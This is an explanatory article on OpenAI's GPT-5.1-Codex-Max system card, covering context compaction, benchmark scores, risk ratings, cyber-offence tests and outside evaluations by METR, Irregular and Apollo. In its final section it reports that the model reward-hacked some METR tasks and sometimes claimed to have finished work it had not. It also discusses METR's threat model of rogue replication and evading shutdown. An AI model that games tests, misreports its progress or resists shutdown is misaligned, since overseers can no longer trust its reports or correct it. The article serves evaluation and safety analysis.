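# OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card and Its Long-Running Coding Agent

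## What is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and how does it work on one task for hours?

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an AI model for writing software that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. OpenAI built it for jobs too long for its earlier coding models, such as restructuring a whole codebase. The launch post, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), reports that the model has worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI also published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, risk ratings and safeguards. OpenAI treated the model as capable enough in biology to need special safeguards, but judged that it fell short of that level in hacking and in automating AI research.

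OpenAI followed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and by November 2026 it was steering developers who still used GPT-5.3-Codex towards GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is no longer available. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Codex Model Sunset* that on 14 April 2026 OpenAI removed it from the Codex menu for people signed in through ChatGPT. A *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum set 23 July 2026 as the end of access through the API, which other programs use to call the model.

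### The loop inside Codex

Codex is OpenAI's family of coding agents: a command-line program, a cloud version and an extension for code editors. Each combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its history. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) described how the model and scaffold work together.

A user types a request, say to fix a failing test. Codex combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends it all to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a command. Codex runs any requested command on the computer, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. So the model can open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error and change the line again, for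 as many rounds as the task takes. By default, the commands run inside a sandbox that limits file changes and network access. The loop stops when the model returns a final message. The main product is usually the edited code on disk, and the message just tells the user that the work is done.

The model keeps no memory between rounds, so Codex resends the whole history every time, and the history keeps growing. Models read text as tokens, which are numbers standing for short fragments of text. A model's context window is the most tokens it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Koog's *GPT5_1CodexMax*, a page of documentation for a programming library, lists this model's context window as 400,000 tokens, of which output can take up to 128,000. A long task can still fill that window, because test logs and source files are long, and Bolin noted that an agent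 might make hundreds of tool calls in answering one request.

The earlier GPT-5-Codex also had a 400,000-token context window. The new model runs longer because it uses a window of the same size many times.

### Compaction, step by step

OpenAI's name for this is compaction: shortening a session's history as the window fills, so that the model can carry on in a fresh one. It goes roughly like this:

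1. Codex keeps track of the session's length. When the token count passes a set limit, it interrupts the loop.
2. It replaces the long history with a much shorter stand-in that is meant to keep what matters.
3. It starts a new window containing the stand-in and the request still in progress.
4. The model continues, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, Codex may pause to compact its context either before it passes on a new message from the user or in the middle of a long chain of commands, once the latest results are in. In the second case, it keeps the pending request and replays it into the shortened context, so the user doesn't have to do anything.

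What the stand-in contains has changed over time. In an early version the user had to type a command, and Codex then asked the model for a summary of the conversation. The code change *feat: context compaction* set out a version in which Codex stops the model when the window gets too full, asks it for a summary, and restarts it from a "bridge" made of that summary plus all the user's previous messages. Anyone could read such a bridge. By January 2026, Bolin wrote, Codex was instead calling a dedicated OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, which "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Users can't inspect that item, so if the agent forgets something they have no direct way to check whether compaction dropped it. (Bolin gave no date for the switch, which leaves it unclear which method the model used at launch.)

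A scaffold can give almost any model a summary of its earlier work. The novelty OpenAI claimed was in the training. It called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model "natively trained" to operate across several context windows. OpenAI doesn't explain in the launch post or the system card what that training consisted of.

Some arithmetic shows what compaction buys. Take the 400,000-token window, and suppose for illustration that Codex compacts at 250,000 tokens, to leave room for output, and that the stand-in takes up 10,000. The first window then holds 250,000 tokens of work. Every later window starts with 10,000 tokens already in use and has room for 240,000 more. Over ten windows, which is the number OpenAI allowed in its cybersecurity tests, the total is

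250,000 + 9 × 240,000 = 2,410,000 tokens.

This fits OpenAI's description of the model working over "millions of tokens" in a single task. If each round of the loop uses about 2,000 tokens, the agent gets about 1,200 rounds, compared with 200 in one full window.

In the same example, the model in its tenth window can see at most 250,000 of the 2.4 million tokens, about a tenth, and everything from the first nine windows has to fit into the 10,000-token stand-in. The model can reopen the edited files on disk, but it may lose knowledge that was never written to a file, for instance that a certain fix was tried in the second hour and broke something else. It may then try the same fix again. Keeping the user's messages word for word, as the bridge did, preserves the instructions but not the agent's own discoveries. How often such losses matter has to be tested, and outside testers found little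 or uneven benefit from compaction.

### What OpenAI claimed at launch

OpenAI's most striking launch claim is that, in internal evaluations, it "observed" the model working on tasks for more than 24 hours, fixing test failures and ultimately delivering a successful result. This is also the hardest claim to assess, because OpenAI didn't publish the tasks, how many such runs it tried, or what share of them succeeded. Its demonstration was a trimmed and sped-up video of the model restructuring the code of the Codex command-line program. Running time is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a slow agent, or one waiting on slow tests, will take longer to do the same job. The claim is decent evidence that the model can keep working for a day, but much weaker evidence that a day of work reliably produces something usable.

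Users can set the model's "reasoning effort", or how long it thinks before it acts, and this thinking uses tokens. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. With both models at medium effort, OpenAI found that the new one did better while using 30% fewer thinking tokens, though it did not give the two scores.

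It did give scores for a different comparison:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.1-Codex, high effort | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extra high effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in open-source projects | 73.7% | 77.9% | 4.2 |
| SWE-Lancer, coding tasks | Complete real freelance programming jobs | 66.3% | 79.9% | 13.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out tasks at a computer's command line | 52.8% | 58.1% | 5.3 |

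The two models were run at different effort settings. "Extra high", introduced with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, lets the model think for longer in search of a better answer. If OpenAI had run both models at "high", the table would have shown how much the model itself had improved. Instead, the gains combine a better model with more thinking time, and the two can't be separated using OpenAI's published figures. Compaction was also switched on. The right-hand column is therefore a useful guide to what a user could get from the new product at its highest effort setting, but an upper estimate of the progress from one model to the next.

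The software developer Simon Willison compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's scores with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's model led narrowly on SWE-bench Verified and more clearly on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini scored 76.2% and Claude 77.2%, which put OpenAI's model ahead of Claude by 0.7 points, or three or four problems out of 500. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini scored 54.2% and Claude 42.8%. Willison thought compaction was the most intriguing part of the announcement.

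OpenAI also reported that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week, and that these engineers had shipped roughly 70% more pull requests (proposed code changes) since adopting it. The 70% figure covers Codex as a whole, and most of that period must predate the new model. It also doesn't measure the size or value of the pull requests.

### How OpenAI rates a model's dangers

The ratings in the system card follow OpenAI's policy for severe risks, first published in December 2023. The version in force in November 2025 was version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's other safety policies cover lesser harms.

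The framework tracks three risk areas and sets two thresholds in each. High covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk first. Critical covers capabilities that could open up a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so its rule in all three areas was to halt further development until it had.

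| Risk area | High, in short | What High requires | OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Strict security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Treated as High |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Strict security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale use inside OpenAI; contributions to cyberdefence | Below High |
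| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strict security controls | Below High |

To rate the model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Under the framework, testers are supposed to look for the model's full ability, using the highest settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get out of the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming or tests by outsiders. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them,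 because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

If the group finds that a model has reached High, it also reviews the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is a fairly weak internal check, since those who want to launch a product also choose who reviews it, and no outsider has a veto under the framework.

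Version 2 had loosened the rule on releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but Version 2 allowed it to release a "high risk" model with appropriate precautions. Version 2 also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, provided OpenAI announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

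OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would "evolve" the framework because its upcoming Astra model looked likely to be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. This further revision did not apply to the November 2025 decision.

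The three ratings differed greatly in how much they mattered to that decision. OpenAI continued to treat the model as High in biology, as it had GPT-5, and kept the same safeguards. That rating already required the strict security controls, which are all that a High rating in self-improvement would have required. A High rating in cybersecurity would have added safeguards against misuse by hackers and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against the model acting against its operators' wishes.

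## Why did OpenAI rate its hacking ability below the High threshold?

OpenAI gave this rating mainly because it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made mistakes too often for the large-scale hacking that the High threshold describes, even though the model completed many simulated attacks in tests.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI looked at past incidents in which attackers had done severe harm by either route and found that all of them took three skills: discovering advanced exploits (ways to use a vulnerability to break in), carrying an attack through from goal to result, and doing so consistently,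 so that the attacker can scale up the damage or stay hidden. It then chose tests for these skills.

### Three tests and how OpenAI scored them

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player must break into a program or service, or defeat a cipher, to retrieve hidden text called the flag. OpenAI used publicly available challenges that its in-house expert judged to need professional-level skill. It gave the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools, ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). GPT-5-Codex, released between the two, scored 50%, according to *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025) by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

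CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 challenges built on real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI had trouble moving some of them to its own systems and ran 34. The model had to probe each application from outside, without its source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, so the test mostly measures how often the model succeeds. The model scored 80% on pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, up from 53% by Mowshowitz's account.

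A model can score much higher on pass@12 than on pass@1. If it solves a task on 10% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 10%. The chance that 12 attempts in a row all fail is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so the model solves the task at least once about 72% of the time, and its pass@12 is 72%. Pass@12 measures whether the model can do a task at all, which matters when an attacker can retry without consequence, while pass@1 measures how consistently it succeeds, which matters when a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Even if each step of an attack works 80% of the time, a five-step attack works only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

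The Cyber Range, OpenAI's own set of simulated computer networks, is the closest of its tests to a real attack. The model gets an abstract goal and has to make a plan and chain together several exploits. OpenAI listed nine scenarios but scored only eight, having withdrawn one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six, including all four of the scored scenarios that OpenAI had used before. GPT-5 had passed none of those four, and GPT-5-Codex had passed two. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed the most sophisticated scenario, which required it to control a machine over an unstable connection and then gain higher privileges there. OpenAI marked the remaining scenario, Leaked Token, as partly passed because the model reached the goal through an unintended misconfiguration.

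A model passed a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. One that succeeds 10% of the time would have about an 81% chance of passing. So the Cyber Range, OpenAI's most realistic test, also measured whether a model could succeed at all. The published evidence on consistency came almost entirely from 34 web-application challenges.

### "Necessary but not sufficient"

All three tests are easier than attacking a well-defended organisation, as OpenAI acknowledged. Capture-the-flag challenges have scripted solutions and test isolated skills. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less broadly useful in operations than flaws in operating systems. The Cyber Range had no defenders to detect and shut out the intruder, and its networks lacked the clutter of real ones, which makes the right path easier to find. OpenAI concluded that excelling on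 all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so a model that does so might still fail against a hardened target.

Mowshowitz objected that a model which excels at every test should count as at least High. If OpenAI disagrees, he argued, it needs harder tests. He also thought the model deserved credit for Leaked Token, since finding an unplanned way in is no less worrying than finding the planned one. That seems right to me as a matter of security, because real attackers use any way in they can find.

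The wider objection is also reasonable. If no score on the available tests could earn a High rating, the tests can only support a lower one, and the rating depends on judgement inside the company. But the November decision didn't depend on this dispute, because the model had not excelled on all three tests by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI had also set threshold scores, and it reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed them on both capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench. OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds, however, so outsiders couldn't tell whether 80% on CVE-Bench was a near miss.

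OpenAI set a high bar for consistency because, in its view, a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with hacking at scale. That reasoning is persuasive if the attacker is a spy who has to stay unnoticed inside one well-guarded network, but less so if the attacker is a criminal who tries thousands of weakly guarded websites and can tolerate one failure in five. Many of those websites fall outside the definition's first route because they are not "reasonably hardened", though the harm from attacking them could still be large.

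### Irregular found no improvement

Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for cyber risk, ran its own challenges on the final version of the model, which covered attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection.

| Difficulty | Challenges | GPT-5 solved | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Medium | 17 | 11 | 9 |
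| Hard | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and saw no sign that the model could automate operations against reasonably hardened targets. These findings support OpenAI's rating, but they are hard to reconcile with a jump from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's own challenges. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI showed too little curiosity about the mismatch.

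One possible explanation, according to OpenAI, is that Irregular had not made full use of compaction. The firm had the necessary software but not enough time to experiment with it extensively. OpenAI used compaction in its own tests and named the ability to keep working on long tasks as one of the main causes of the higher scores. Hacking tasks run long because they involve trying many paths.

The explanation is plausible. If Irregular was mostly measuring what each model could do within a single context window, two models that differ mainly in how long they can work should get similar scores. The drop of three challenges out of 41 is small enough to be chance. Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex a month later, with automatic compaction switched on, also give the explanation some support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports average success rates of 79% on network attacks,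 80% on vulnerabilities and 49% on evasion, using only medium and hard challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had averaged 37%, 41% and 43% with the easy ones included.

But GPT-5.2-Codex was also a newer model, and another result suggests that compaction may not explain most of the improvement. In February 2026 Irregular reran its challenges on GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, using its own scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 100%, 80% and 53%. These scores matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex's 86%, 72% and 53% with compaction on. (OpenAI doesn't say whether Irregular's scaffold used compaction.) A more direct test would be to give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the same 41 challenges with compaction working properly, but neither of those two later cards reports one.

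Irregular's findings support the rating less strongly than they appear to. Codex users get compaction automatically, so Irregular may have tested a less capable system than the one OpenAI released.

### The Safety Advisory Group's decision

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence as a whole, found that the model did not meet the criteria for High, and recommended against that classification. It also recognised "meaningful improvements" over earlier models and made four recommendations to OpenAI's leadership:

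- make the cyber tests harder
- invest faster in cybersecurity safeguards
- keep making sure that outside testers can bring out a model's full ability
- consider whether to assess other ways of causing cyber harm, besides the framework's two routes

The group therefore shared some of the critics' doubts about the tests. The last recommendation goes further by raising the possibility that a model could be dangerous without meeting the definition of High.

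### What happened in the next eleven weeks

On 10 December 2025, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI warned that capabilities would probably keep rising and said it was now planning as though each new model could reach High. It also defined High differently, as a model that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting a human attacker is an easier standard to meet than automating the operation, so the November rating looks less certain under this wording.

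OpenAI's Fouad Matin gave the best defence of the rating in an interview for Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. Matin attributed the rise in hacking ability to models working for longer periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible, and said that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". The November tests couldn't check this, because the Cyber Range had no active defences. OpenAI later added a scenario in which the model had to avoid setting off alarms, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed it. This gives Matin's claim some support, but only from one scenario.

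OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports that a security engineer, Andrew MacPherson, found real vulnerabilities with help from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. MacPherson, of Privy, a company owned by the payments firm Stripe, was using the model and other coding agents to study a known critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. MacPherson first asked the model to work out the flaw from the published fix, then tried a larger volume of repeated prompts, but neither approach worked. MacPherson then guided the agent through standard defensive work: setting up a test copy, considering where it might be open to attack, and feeding it malformed inputs. The agent found unexpected behaviour that led, within a week, to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which MacPherson reported to the React team.

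I think the case mostly supports the rating as the framework words it, because the definition requires automation, and here the unguided attempts failed and an expert had to direct the successful one. But the case does count against Irregular's more reassuring conclusion that its results gave no sign the model could enable the discovery of relevant vulnerabilities, since the model seems to have helped an expert discover some within weeks of its release. How much it helped is unclear, because MacPherson also used other agents and the account comes from an OpenAI product announcement.

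OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December and kept it below High, again for lack of consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could no longer rule it out because the model had passed every "canary" threshold, a test score meant to give early warning. In the card, OpenAI still described excelling on the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. In practice, though, it treated a model that passed them all as High, which is roughly what Mowshowitz had asked for.

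The gap between the two models on CVE-Bench was tiny: 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. The Cyber Range separated them more clearly. OpenAI kept adding scenarios to it, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| System card | Scenarios | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
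|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 11 | 82% | 64% | 73% | not included |
| February 2026 | 15 | 60% | 47% | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score dropped from 82% to 60% because it failed all four of the scenarios added in February. It still beat both GPT-5.2 models, though OpenAI had not run GPT-5.2 Thinking on the four new scenarios, and that model's 47% score counts them as failures. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of the four, as well as the unstable-connection scenario that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed in November. In one of the new scenarios, it had to discover without help that a server was running a modified program, and then find the flaw in that program. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key technical details.

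OpenAI was not entirely careful in its scoring. In the text of the February card, it says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved Leaked Token, but in the table it lists that model as failing and GPT-5.2-Codex as passing. The 60% score matches the table, since nine passes out of 15 make 60% and ten would make 67%. More oddly, the earlier cards treat unintended solutions inconsistently. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "partial" for reaching the goal by an unintended path. In December, it listed this as a failure, yet it gave GPT-5.2-Codex a full pass for a solution that also used an unintended path. One scenario doesn't change the overall picture, but it shows that a score can depend heavily on the marker's judgment.

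On the published numbers, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max belongs below the line OpenAI drew in February. It trailed GPT-5.3-Codex by ten points on CVE-Bench and twenty on the Cyber Range. Even GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-6 Astra later averaged 59% on that test, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The November rating was therefore defensible, although the margin lasted only eleven weeks.

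In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating in November, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

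## Could it automate AI research, and did it deceive its testers?

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of a good research engineer. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, judged that neither this model nor OpenAI's next few would be likely to greatly speed up AI research or to survive outside human control. But the model cheated on a few of METR's tasks, and a second outside tester, Apollo Research, found that it sometimes pretended to have finished its work.

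### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI used five tests to compare GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its High standard, a strong mid-career research engineer, and Mowshowitz listed the scores in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*:

| Test | What the model must do | What the score counts | Earlier score | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Complete real freelance programming jobs | Jobs that pass every test | 67% | 80% |
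| PaperBench-10 | Reproduce ten AI research papers from scratch | Graded steps completed | 24% (GPT-5), 34% (GPT-5.1) | 40% |
| MLE-bench-30 | Train models for 30 past data-science competitions | Competitions with at least a bronze medal | 8% (GPT-5), 12% (GPT-5.1) | 17% |
| OpenAI PRs | Repeat code changes that OpenAI employees made | Changes that pass hidden tests | 45% | 53% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Find the causes of 20 real problems that held up OpenAI projects | Problems diagnosed correctly | 2% (GPT-5) | 8% |

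OpenAI called the improvement modest and reported that the model did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for High, which the card's text doesn't give. The model did best on the two tests where a person had already defined the job and written a check for the answer, and worst on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, where it had to work out what had gone wrong.

That last test drew the most attention. Each of its 20 problems had taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve and had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and the records of the failed run, and has to explain, for example, why performance suddenly dropped. An AI that could do this reliably would save researchers time on problems that hold up major projects. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out the rise from 2% to 8%. Mowshowitz called it "a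 really big deal", and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, said that it deserved more attention and was a sign of "more to come".

They were right about which test matters most, but the jump from 2% to 8% is weak evidence. The test has 20 problems, each worth five points, so the rise amounts to about one more problem solved. Since 2% is less than half a problem and 8% is 1.6 problems, OpenAI must have averaged over several attempts. Later models also didn't improve at every step. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex on the same test.

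### METR's two threats

METR asked a different question from OpenAI's. It considered two abilities that it thinks an AI would probably need before there was a serious risk of AI taking over from humans:

- **AI R&D automation:** speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with having no AI help, or otherwise setting off a rapid cycle of AI improving AI.
- **Rogue replication:** acquiring the money and computers it needs to run independently of humans, keeping them, and evading attempts to shut it down.

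Both are much harder than reaching High. Giving every researcher a good engineer as an assistant would help a lot, but it wouldn't make them ten times faster. METR's conclusion could therefore be right even if OpenAI had rated the model too low.

Either threat could also arise inside OpenAI before the company released anything. So besides testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used its time-horizon measure to try to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the following six months.

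### How METR measured the model

METR gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. For most of them it had paid skilled people to do the same task and timed them. It then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The curve is a logistic one, which can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

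METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 to 350 minutes) and an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes (9 to 80 minutes). These estimates imply a β of about 0.8, which would give the model roughly a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour one.

A horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes doesn't contradict OpenAI's report that the model worked for more than 24 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI spends on it. The horizon also doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

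GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model gained 25 minutes. That gain is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, but most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in much the same way. METR considered the gain real, modest and in line with the trend of previous years. METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget yet, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

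### Why METR thought even 20 hours would be too little

For its projection, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get ranges of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and plausible horizons for this one. It backdated the starting point by 60 days in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before the release. Then it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for each future date. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the November estimate. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours.

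It then argued that a 20-hour model would still not be dangerous in either of the two ways. Such a model would fail about half the time at jobs like writing a text adventure game to a specification, when those jobs take an expert 20 hours. It would probably reach an 80% success rate only on jobs about a quarter as long. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's own early-2025 study, experienced programmers got little or no faster with AI help, although the models of the time already had horizons of about an hour.

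A tenfold speed-up would also need almost no human checking. If reviewing and correcting the AI's code takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand, an engineer could work at most ten times faster, even if the AI worked instantly. Rogue replication would require an AI to run complicated operations reliably while police and fraud teams tried to stop it.

This is a good argument against a tenfold speed-up within six months, and the point about checking seems especially hard to rebut. But the argument depends on trends holding, and METR acknowledged that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break them. Mowshowitz replied that six months is not a long period to be confident about, even for someone who fully trusts METR's judgement.

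### Checks and assurances

METR looked for ways in which it might have badly underestimated the model.

The first was cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacking, and human reviewers confirmed 14. METR scored those 14 as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes.

METR also found seven faulty tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Without them, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR's most generous estimate, which excluded those tasks and counted cheating as success, was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR thought this "still seems far from concerning". That seems right for the middle of the range, but the top is above the worst case that METR projected for April, and METR reported no projection from this starting point.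 A better reason not to worry is that the estimate includes successful cheats, which don't show that the model can do the task.

Two projects outside the main suite supported the same conclusion. METR asked the model to write a program for planning stargazing trips and to build a text adventure game. METR thought each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The final model and an earlier version together made five attempts at each project, and all ten failed. GPT-5 had also failed at both, though one of the newer stargazing attempts got notably further than GPT-5's.

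METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify. OpenAI said, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results

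For instance, if OpenAI had held back a much better scaffold, METR's figure could have been far too low, and METR's other checks might not have revealed this.

### Compaction made little difference

METR also tried the Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. In its preliminary results, both did worse than its usual scaffold, and the Codex scaffold did much worse, with a time horizon below an hour. The system card reports more mildly that METR "did not find that the model performed significantly better" with compaction.

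METR couldn't run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. It suspected that Codex suits a different style of work from the one in METR's tests, and it had spent far more time refining its own scaffold than the simple one. So the result shows that a good scaffold of another kind could get at least as much out of the model on these tasks, but not that compaction is useless.

Apollo turned compaction on and reran every type of task on which at least one attempt had used more than 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall but fell in some settings. This result and Irregular's limited trial provide little outside support for OpenAI's claim that compaction greatly helps on long tasks.

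### Did the projection hold?

It did for the OpenAI models that METR measured. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max barely changed. In January, METR (2026) listed it at 173 minutes, with an interval from 81 to 411, still using the old set of tasks. A larger set introduced that month raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, so horizons from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

In April 2026, METR added GPT-5.4 to its public list. GPT-5.4's horizon was about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure, according to an AI-generated article by Smith on gentic.news. That is less than half the worst case for that month. METR had no estimate for GPT-5.5 when it updated the list in May.

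In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Even if OpenAI had the model 60 days earlier, the central estimate would still have been below METR's limit. But METR did not consider the estimate robust because the model cheated so often. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71. In November 2025, the choice of how to count cheating had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by only about 40%.

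Other companies came closer to the limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but warned against taking the number literally, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and it has only guessed how long many of them take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower any model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the range would be about 70 minutes to just over six hours. The doubling time, on which the projection mostly depends, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

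In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, took the 2h42m result as a sign that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Kokotajlo's own estimate had moved back to around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The following year, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put progress several months ahead of the scenario.

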